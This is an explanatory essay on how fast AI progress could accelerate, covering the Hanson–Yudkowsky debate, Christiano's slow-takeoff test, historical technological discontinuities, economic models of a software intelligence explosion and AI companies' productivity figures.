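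He then described Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better ones. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he demonstrated interactive text, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

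In *Friendly Teams*, one of the 2008 posts, Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the community matters. Suppose 100,000 equally capable people work on software tools and together make them 20% better each year. A firm that employs 1,000 of them, and uses everyone else's improvements while hiding its own, would gain only about 0.2 percentage points a year on its rivals. To contribute as much as everyone else combined, its staff would have to be about 100 times as productive as the others.

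Engelbart is only one case, though, and his tools sped up only part of the work. If filing, retyping and sharing documents take a fifth of an engineer's time, and a computer makes them instant, the engineer gets 25% more done but still thinks at the same speed.

### Brains and self-rewriting code

Yudkowsky thought that brains and self-rewriting code were different in kind from a computer mouse or a lathe. Like Vinge, he pointed out that people design things much faster than natural selection does. Nobody could have predicted this speed-up by extrapolating from the earlier pace of evolution.

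He also distinguished between the things a process improves and the process itself. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but they did not change how it works. The few exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, each began a new period in the history of life. Similarly, scientists build on earlier discoveries, but they do it with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI system that understood its own code could improve the part of itself that makes the improvements.

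Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He thought an AI system that put much of its effort into improving itself would either stall or take off, depending on whether it was above the threshold he had described in his 1998 account of a seed AI.

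It also explained, in his view, why Engelbart failed where the first humans had succeeded. He thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output became part of the competitor, which he called "recursivity". A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but does not make the engineer cleverer, whereas an AI system with a better way of learning may be better at finding the next improvement.

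Hanson replied that he was unsure he understood the term and saw no reason why AI systems should build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do. Growth economists had spent decades working out which changes raise the growth rate and which do not. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain how his two kinds of improvement compared with the economists' distinction.

Yudkowsky gave a good reason to treat self-rewriting code as a new case, but not to expect a particular speed of improvement. Even if a program could rewrite every part of itself, each rewrite might be much harder than the last. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors, and that each step towards the human brain did not seem to have taken exponentially longer. But that is one example, from a process very unlike engineering, and he said himself that such analogies were good for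 qualitative predictions at best.

### Whether improvements would spread

In one post, Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. He adds that both species would gain from trade even if chimpanzees were worse at everything. The believer thinks humans will leave chimpanzees far behind but can only guess at the reason. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or the mind works only once its last part is in place.

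Chimpanzees did not become humans' trading partners. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes another of Yudkowsky's arguments from the debate, that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. If so, AI might become far more powerful when it crosses that threshold, even without improving itself, though Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would produce the most abrupt change.

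Hanson accepted that humans had left chimpanzees behind but explained it differently. Species cannot easily exchange useful genes, so an improvement in human brains could spread only as humans spread. People can copy one another's ideas, and this had limited the advantage of whoever had an idea first. He asked what would stop copying from having the same effect with AI.

Hanson had already listed about fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if firms can see what their rivals are doing, use the same technical standards or buy parts from one another. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all others, but the gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated. He attributed this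 difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky replied that a person could not install an improved brain algorithm or faster neurons, so humans would be unable to use AI systems' improvements even if the systems traded them with one another. This is a good reason to think that people could fall behind machines, but it does not explain why one machine would leave all the others behind. A rival company with a similar system could run the better code as soon as it had a copy, and might need only a description of the method. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on why one AI system's improvements would not soon reach the others. He called this the key point that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue clearly.

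One firm's ability to outrun the rest of the economy therefore depends heavily on secrecy. Companies lose secrets when their researchers publish or change jobs. Sufficiently capable AI might reduce these leaks, because a firm that used it for most of its research would have fewer people who could take its methods elsewhere. But the AI's files would be easy to copy, so a single theft could wipe out the firm's entire lead.

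### Christiano's case for earlier, slower change

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a test for whether the transition would be sudden. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would pass the test. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although it would be the fastest sustained growth the world economy has ever had.

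He argued mainly that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Companies would therefore be using worse versions widely before anyone built the powerful one. He applied the same argument to self-improvement, saying that a weaker system could also improve itself, but more slowly. By the time a firm had the best system, its rivals would already be rich and have systems nearly as good.

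Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument on the other side, but still a weak one. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for inventing things. Engineers would try to make every early AI system as useful as possible, so even one with a chimpanzee's overall ability would be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

Whether growth passes his test depends on how fast the output of AI rises. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a reply that works through the case in which machines can fully replace people, so that total output is human output plus AI output:

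- If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to three times as much. In the four years before that, AI has grown from almost nothing to equal human output, which has already doubled the economy. Growth passes the test.
- If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. The economy has then grown by little more than an eighth because of AI in the previous four years, so growth fails the test.

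In the second case, a new activity can surprise people in the rest of the economy by growing very fast, much as Hanson's growth modes do. The growth can be smooth and does not require a leap in technology.

One of Christiano's readers suggested another way to fail the test. A new algorithm sometimes changes how the work grows with the size of the problem, rather than speeding up the calculation by a few percent. Sorting a million names by comparing each one with every other takes roughly a trillion steps, while a good method takes about 20 million. If a discovery of this kind remained to be made in AI, it might lead to sudden improvement on existing computers. Christiano knew of no such discovery that had had a large economic effect, but said that even one would make him more sympathetic. The reader could offer only an unpublished example from a small field.

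Daniel Kokotajlo applied a version of the test to estimates of past world output, asking whether output had ever doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He describes a near-exception in the Middle Ages, when growth briefly sped up after output had fallen, but it technically doesn't count because output had doubled earlier. The estimates for those centuries are too rough to be strong evidence.

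### Jumps in the history of invention

Christiano thought his argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts made the most systematic search for other exceptions. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for pictures of graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for data on the suggestions and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came.

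They usually assumed the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, and required at least two earlier data points. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning it clearly broke an established pattern. In a patchy or erratic record, a new point may be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were at least a hundred years. Most were not robust. Only ten events produced a robust jump of a century or more, and they are a strange collection:

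| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
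| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

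Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of this size. The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so a random sample of technologies would probably have a lower share. Someone involved in the project explained in a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* that 32% is the share of strong candidates that survived closer checking. But large jumps do happen, and Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they had turned out to be more common than she had thought.

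Many of the jumps were in features that had little to do with a product's value. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after a month.

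Grace found the same pattern across the whole collection. Measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Buyers care about many features, including price, so a large gain in one may add little to what a product is worth.

Other jumps came when a gradually improving technology passed a threshold, as when aeroplanes broke the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that an ocean liner first averaged in about 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles, which aeroplanes took another sixteen years to achieve. By then they were much faster, and the first to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as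 the best liner.

Armies had already used thousands of aeroplanes in the First World War, so someone who followed aviation could have foreseen the 1919 jump in the Atlantic record, though it would have astonished someone who watched only the record. This fits Christiano's argument quite well. Earlier, worse aeroplanes were useless for crossing the Atlantic but valuable for other tasks, and aeroplanes had changed the world before they could do the hardest task.

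Nuclear weapons fit this pattern less well. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so a much smaller bomb would not have worked. By the time scientists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort, and the American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 money. An AI breakthrough might happen the same way if an unexpected discovery became useful only at a large scale. However, AI developers have been selling weaker systems for years.

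### Macroinventions and microinventions

Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors were likely to have used it widely. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a lead of four years over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up the methods behind modern AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Printing did not cause an unusually large jump in the number of books, but book production began to double every 43 years instead of every 104.

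The economic historian Joel Mokyr's distinction between macroinventions and microinventions, from *The Lever of Riches* (1990), helps to explain these cases. A macroinvention is a radically new idea without a clear precedent, while a microinvention is a small step that makes an existing technique cheaper, more reliable or easier to use. Mokyr thought that microinventions accounted for most gains in productivity, but that they would eventually run into diminishing returns without new macroinventions.

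The steam engine was a sudden invention whose effect on output was slow. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was a new kind of machine, but it burned so much coal that it was mostly useful for pumping water out of coal mines. Over more than a century, engineers cut the coal needed for a given amount of work by about nine-tenths, and steam engines spread to factories, railways and ships.

Mokyr's distinction partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson's thousands of small insights are microinventions, and the history of steam supports his view that they come from many people and take a long time. But Yudkowsky could accept this and still argue that AI is the macroinvention that changes who makes the small improvements. If machines could make thousands of them in a week, the long delay between Newcomen's engine and the railway would no longer be a guide to how long such improvements take.

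Large jumps also tend to accompany changes in the pace of progress. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, fifteen had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in fourteen of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is more often the start of a period of faster progress, at least for that technology, than an isolated event.

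### Sudden gains on AI tests

Recent AI systems have made some very large jumps on individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out on its own what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory.

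The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose much more steadily. According to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the highest score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, which put it a month or two ahead of the trend.

One reason for the difference is that many tests have a threshold, just as the Atlantic crossing did. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the system has to get every one right. If it is 80% reliable at each step, it finishes about 1% of the tasks. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 98% it finishes 67%. An increase of less than a quarter in its reliability at each step therefore raises its score from almost nothing to two-thirds. ARC-AGI-3 also requires a system to do several things well in succession, though it does not work exactly like this.

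An index smooths out these jumps. If the score on one test out of forty rises by 60 percentage points, a simple average rises by only 1.5. Epoch AI's index also accounts for how hard each test is, but the effect is similar. Scores on easy tests level off early and scores on hard ones start to rise later, so the combined score can keep rising at about the same pace.

Even the rise on ARC-AGI-3 was small by AI Impacts' measure. The best score rose by roughly 7 points a month between March and July. At that pace, the September score would have arrived about three months later than it did. AI Impacts counts a gain as a ten-year jump only if it would have taken more than ten years at the earlier pace, and scores on this test were already rising quickly. The measure suits pyramids better than AI, where a lead of a single year could matter a great deal.

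If one missing skill kept AI from doing most of a valuable job, gaining that skill might make many workers replaceable at once while barely changing the index. A firm's revenue would then be a better warning than its test scores.

### How long AI companies keep their lead

So far no AI company has pulled far ahead of the others. Epoch AI (2026) found that the lead on its index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. The highest score rises by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, so the leading model has usually been only slightly better than the one it replaced.

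Hanson would have expected the lead in AI to change hands often, as it has. The leading companies buy similar chips, hire from the same group of researchers and learn from one another's products. They also sell access to their models, whereas UberTool would have kept its best tools to itself. If having the best model already gave a company a large advantage in building the next one, the lead should have changed hands less often.

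But the index can only rank models that outsiders have been able to test. A company that followed UberTool's plan would keep its best system for its own researchers, and its public models might look no better than anyone else's. The company would lose a lot of sales by keeping the system private, so investors would need to believe in the plan.

A short lead could also become more valuable without getting any longer. Suppose one company is always two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the ability of AI systems doubles once a year, the leader's system is about 12% better. If it doubles every two months, the leader's system is twice as good, and if it doubles every two weeks, about twenty times as good. The rival still reaches the same point two months later, unless the leader has used those two months to stop it. Eric Drexler feared something similar about the first country to have assemblers.

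Frequent changes of leader are therefore good evidence about how strong the feedback is now, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if progress became many times faster. Yudkowsky's threshold makes this especially hard to judge, because anyone comparing only the finished models would see little difference between a system just below it and one far below it. The time rivals take to match a company's improvements would be more informative. If that time grew over several generations of models, Hanson's leaks would no longer be enough for rivals to keep up.

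## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how strongly AI systems could improve themselves, and economists have begun to model and measure this feedback from AI to its own progress. They mostly study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with the number of computer chips and human researchers fixed. This is a claim about the growth rate of one technology, and it doesn't require any single invention to leap ahead. Total output might respond much later, because the rest of the economy has bottlenecks that AI research may not share.

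### Why AI research may escape the economy's bottlenecks

Hospitals and building sites can hold back GDP, but AI researchers can write a better AI training program without waiting for either. An AI company mainly needs researchers, computing power and data. Its researchers work almost entirely on computers, and if AI systems could do their jobs, the company could run as many copies of those systems as its chips allowed.

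Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies of an AI researcher as A × K / c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for running AI systems, and c is the computing power one AI researcher needed at the start. If a company's 10,000 AI researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the company can run 20,000 without buying more chips. In the wider economy, better technology stopped leading to more people once families chose to have fewer children, but in AI research it would lead to more researchers almost immediately.

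Cunningham and colleagues point out that even then, an explosion would not be certain. Extra research effort still has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements (λ has to exceed β in the idea production function), and other inputs must not run short.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

Computing power is the input most likely to run short. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. But they could plan their experiments more carefully, or use small tests to predict the results of large ones.

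How much extra researchers would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If it is above 1, they can make up for scarce chips, and an explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, scarce chips limit research effort however many researchers are added. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software advances, in which case human researchers could have started one by themselves.

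Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job sites, and the price of computing power from what cloud companies charge to rent chips. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so when researchers became 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per researcher.

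This calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful to a researcher in 2014 and in 2024. But the largest AI models have become much larger, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu's second version instead counts how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

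The two versions give different results because computing power became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. For example, if computing power becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger, a small experiment costs a tenth as much, but a full-size one costs ten times as much.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training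 runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same proportion every year, the elasticity would not be affected, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was stable. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

Much depends on whether AI systems would be better than human researchers at learning from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. A fixed advantage would only postpone the bottleneck, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments might avoid it for much longer.

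Some improvements also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a model's initial training by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. If companies stopped adding chips, AI researchers might run out of improvements that work in training runs of the existing size.

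### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement around the whole loop and multiply the effects of its steps:

1. More research effort makes AI software more efficient.
2. More efficient software makes AI systems more capable.
3. More capable systems add to research effort.

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, a gain in research effort eventually leads to a second, larger gain, and progress accelerates by itself.

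For the first step, they assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled every year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. There is almost no evidence on the third step, how much a more capable model increases research effort, so they calculate how large the increase would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, so that a gain of 0.065 points raises it by about 1%, matching the initial increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

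The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. They would have to be roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

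At 9% per point, an initial 1% gain in research effort leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then one of about 0.32%, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, and together they total about 2.3%. The feedback therefore more than doubles the original improvement, but it cannot keep progress accelerating without more chips or more people.

Changing one input can reverse this result. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that AI software as a whole becomes ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. With his figure, 1% more research effort makes software about 2.1% more efficient. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, so 9% is enough.

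Other changes make the loop look much weaker. Engineers self-reported the fourfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The figure also covers only human work, which is one part of research. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same share in research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

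The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity had doubled over only the last four of the 16 points, the current figure would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, because early language models helped researchers little and recent ones do much of their programming.

In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They also write that the evidence for the bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

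### Narrow progress and short spurts

A self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Checking whether a new algorithm uses less computing power is fairly easy, so AI systems can practise this kind of work and learn from the results. They might become extraordinarily good at it, and at mathematics and programming, while making slow progress on work where success is harder to judge. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, for example if an AI system discovered how to learn an unfamiliar job from very few examples.

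The acceleration could also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power that one of them needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. Some programs also have little room for improvement, since one that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

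More money would help relieve these limits. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### Better AI researchers or more of them

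Many models of AI research treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

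Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks it cannot do will hold research back. If it becomes capable of nearly every task but no more efficient, there will be too few AI researchers to do them. For example, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 more can at most double its research, however capable its AI is. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly.

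He estimates a return for each, and both have to be above 1. The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. He estimates this at 1.07, because AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient every year while research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4. If the return were about 7% lower, it would no longer be above 1.

The return for capability is 3.45, but it depends on a long chain of inference. Tadepalli had no list of the tasks that make up AI research, so he used METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the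 growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The 96 test tasks may be a poor guide to the work of a research laboratory.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli tried 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges based on published work. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations, and uncertainty about how fast it grows mattered more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of combinations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

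Other estimates of the return for software vary just as much. The table shows estimates that Tadepalli collected from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column shows how long a roughly thousandfold improvement would take if the first doubling took six months. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling the effort doubles the pace, and that no other input runs short.

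| Estimate | Central value | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10 years |
| Tadepalli, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Just under 3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 months |

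All the ranges except the last include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### How long each round takes

In the usual equations for AI progress, if progress accelerates, AI's ability reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result depends heavily on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of each such round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any given period,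 and AI's ability stays finite however much each round adds.

Growth can be very fast and still remain finite. If a system starts with an ability of 2 on some scale and squares it every three months, its ability reaches 65,536 after a year.

Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. They do in Yudkowsky's example of computers that design faster computers, where each round takes half as long as the last. If each round instead lasts 12 months divided by its number in the series (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds still become arbitrarily short, but not quickly enough. The first thousand take about seven and a half years, and the total time keeps growing without limit as more rounds are added.

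Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

He considers it quite plausible that growth would instead accelerate as AI replaces people in each round, then settle at a much higher rate for a long time once the rounds cannot get any shorter. There would be no singularity, and growth would eventually slow as AI approaches some limit, which might be the best that its kind of software or hardware can do.

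A few months of accelerating progress could not show whether AI ability was heading towards infinity. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would never become infinite. The answer also depends on how ability is measured. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if an AI system stopped making mistakes on the kind of task METR tests, even if it still lacked creativity or could not learn a new job. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, since these would have to shrink rapidly for ability to explode towards infinity.

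### What the companies' figures measure

AI companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions, but so far they have mainly published figures on how much their staff use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers first wrote all their own code, then asked chatbots for short pieces of it, and then used AI agents that can write entire files. OpenAI has released similar figures, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes some of them.

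| Figure | Who collected it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times as productive | METR | What technical workers say about their own work |
| About 4 times as productive | Anthropic | What its staff say about their own work |
| About 8 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024 | Anthropic | The amount of code that enters its products and tools |
| AI's choice better than people's in 64% of cases, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic | Decisions about what to do next in AI research |
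| 3.1 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work | OpenAI | How long the agents run |
| A hundredfold rise in six months | OpenAI | The share of research computing power that its own coding agents use |

These figures suggest that AI is contributing more to research, but none measures how much faster the research is going. Programmers can produce far more code without releasing much more finished software, and an agent can run all day and achieve very little. The hundredfold rise shows that OpenAI considers coding agents worth the computing power, though the share may have started out tiny.

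Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright come closer to measuring capability in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They divided the company's AI research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the list in place of METR's test tasks.

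If AI had quadrupled research effort at the leading companies since early 2025, one might expect AI to be improving faster than before. If it is not, the staff may have overestimated their gains, or harder problems may have used up the extra effort. The latest gains may also not yet have reached any model that outsiders can test.

The most useful missing number is how quickly AI software has become more efficient since 2024. Outsiders can no longer estimate this well, because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use to train models. The loop would probably be close to sustaining itself if efficiency were growing by much more than a factor of three a year without a matching rise in research effort. It would be weaker than Cunningham and colleagues assume if research effort had grown much faster than efficiency.

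Companies could also test the computing bottleneck directly by randomly giving some research teams extra staff or AI agents and others extra computing power. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling only the researchers would add almost as much progress as doubling both, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would look about right. If it would add almost no progress, a software intelligence explosion would look unlikely.

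### How early anyone could tell

Even perfect records of AI progress might give little warning of an explosion. Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average wait between improvements stays the same if growth is steady, but gets shorter with each improvement in an explosion. They calculate how many improvements an observer has to see to tell the two apart, with no more than a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

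Their main example uses an estimate by Alan Chan and colleagues that efficiency doubles about 1.39 times whenever total past research effort doubles. It also assumes that AI's ability currently doubles every four and a half months. If each improvement is a doubling, the explosion takes 19 months on average, and the observer has to see about nine improvements to be confident. By then, less than two months would remain on average.

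Smaller improvements would give earlier warning because there would be more of them to observe. If each one raised AI's ability by 10%, the observer would need to see about 30, and roughly a third of the expected time would then remain.

Real observers would probably do worse than the one in the model, who knows the starting pace and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as soon as it arrives. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a new result is an improvement at all. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, and three of them were taken down a day later because of a sign error.

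The date would also be very hard to predict, because nobody knows how strong the loop is. With one plausible range of values, the model gives a 74% chance that the loop is strong enough for an explosion. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Like Ord, they also find that ability would never become infinite if there were a fixed delay before each improvement could be used.

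The main example leaves very little time to prepare. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year must begin while AI's ability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late for a year-long response to have that chance.

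## What economists forecast, and what markets and output show

The economists who argue publicly about explosive growth are an unusual group, and they disagree widely. Besiroglu, for example, thought explosive growth several times as likely as Clancy did. Surveys show what less involved economists expect, interest rates roughly indicate what investors expect, and official statistics show whether growth has begun to change. This evidence all concerns the growth of total output, so one technology could jump far above its own trend without showing up in any of it.

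### Surveys of economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public. The main question was about average yearly growth in real American GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the economists earned $100 an hour.

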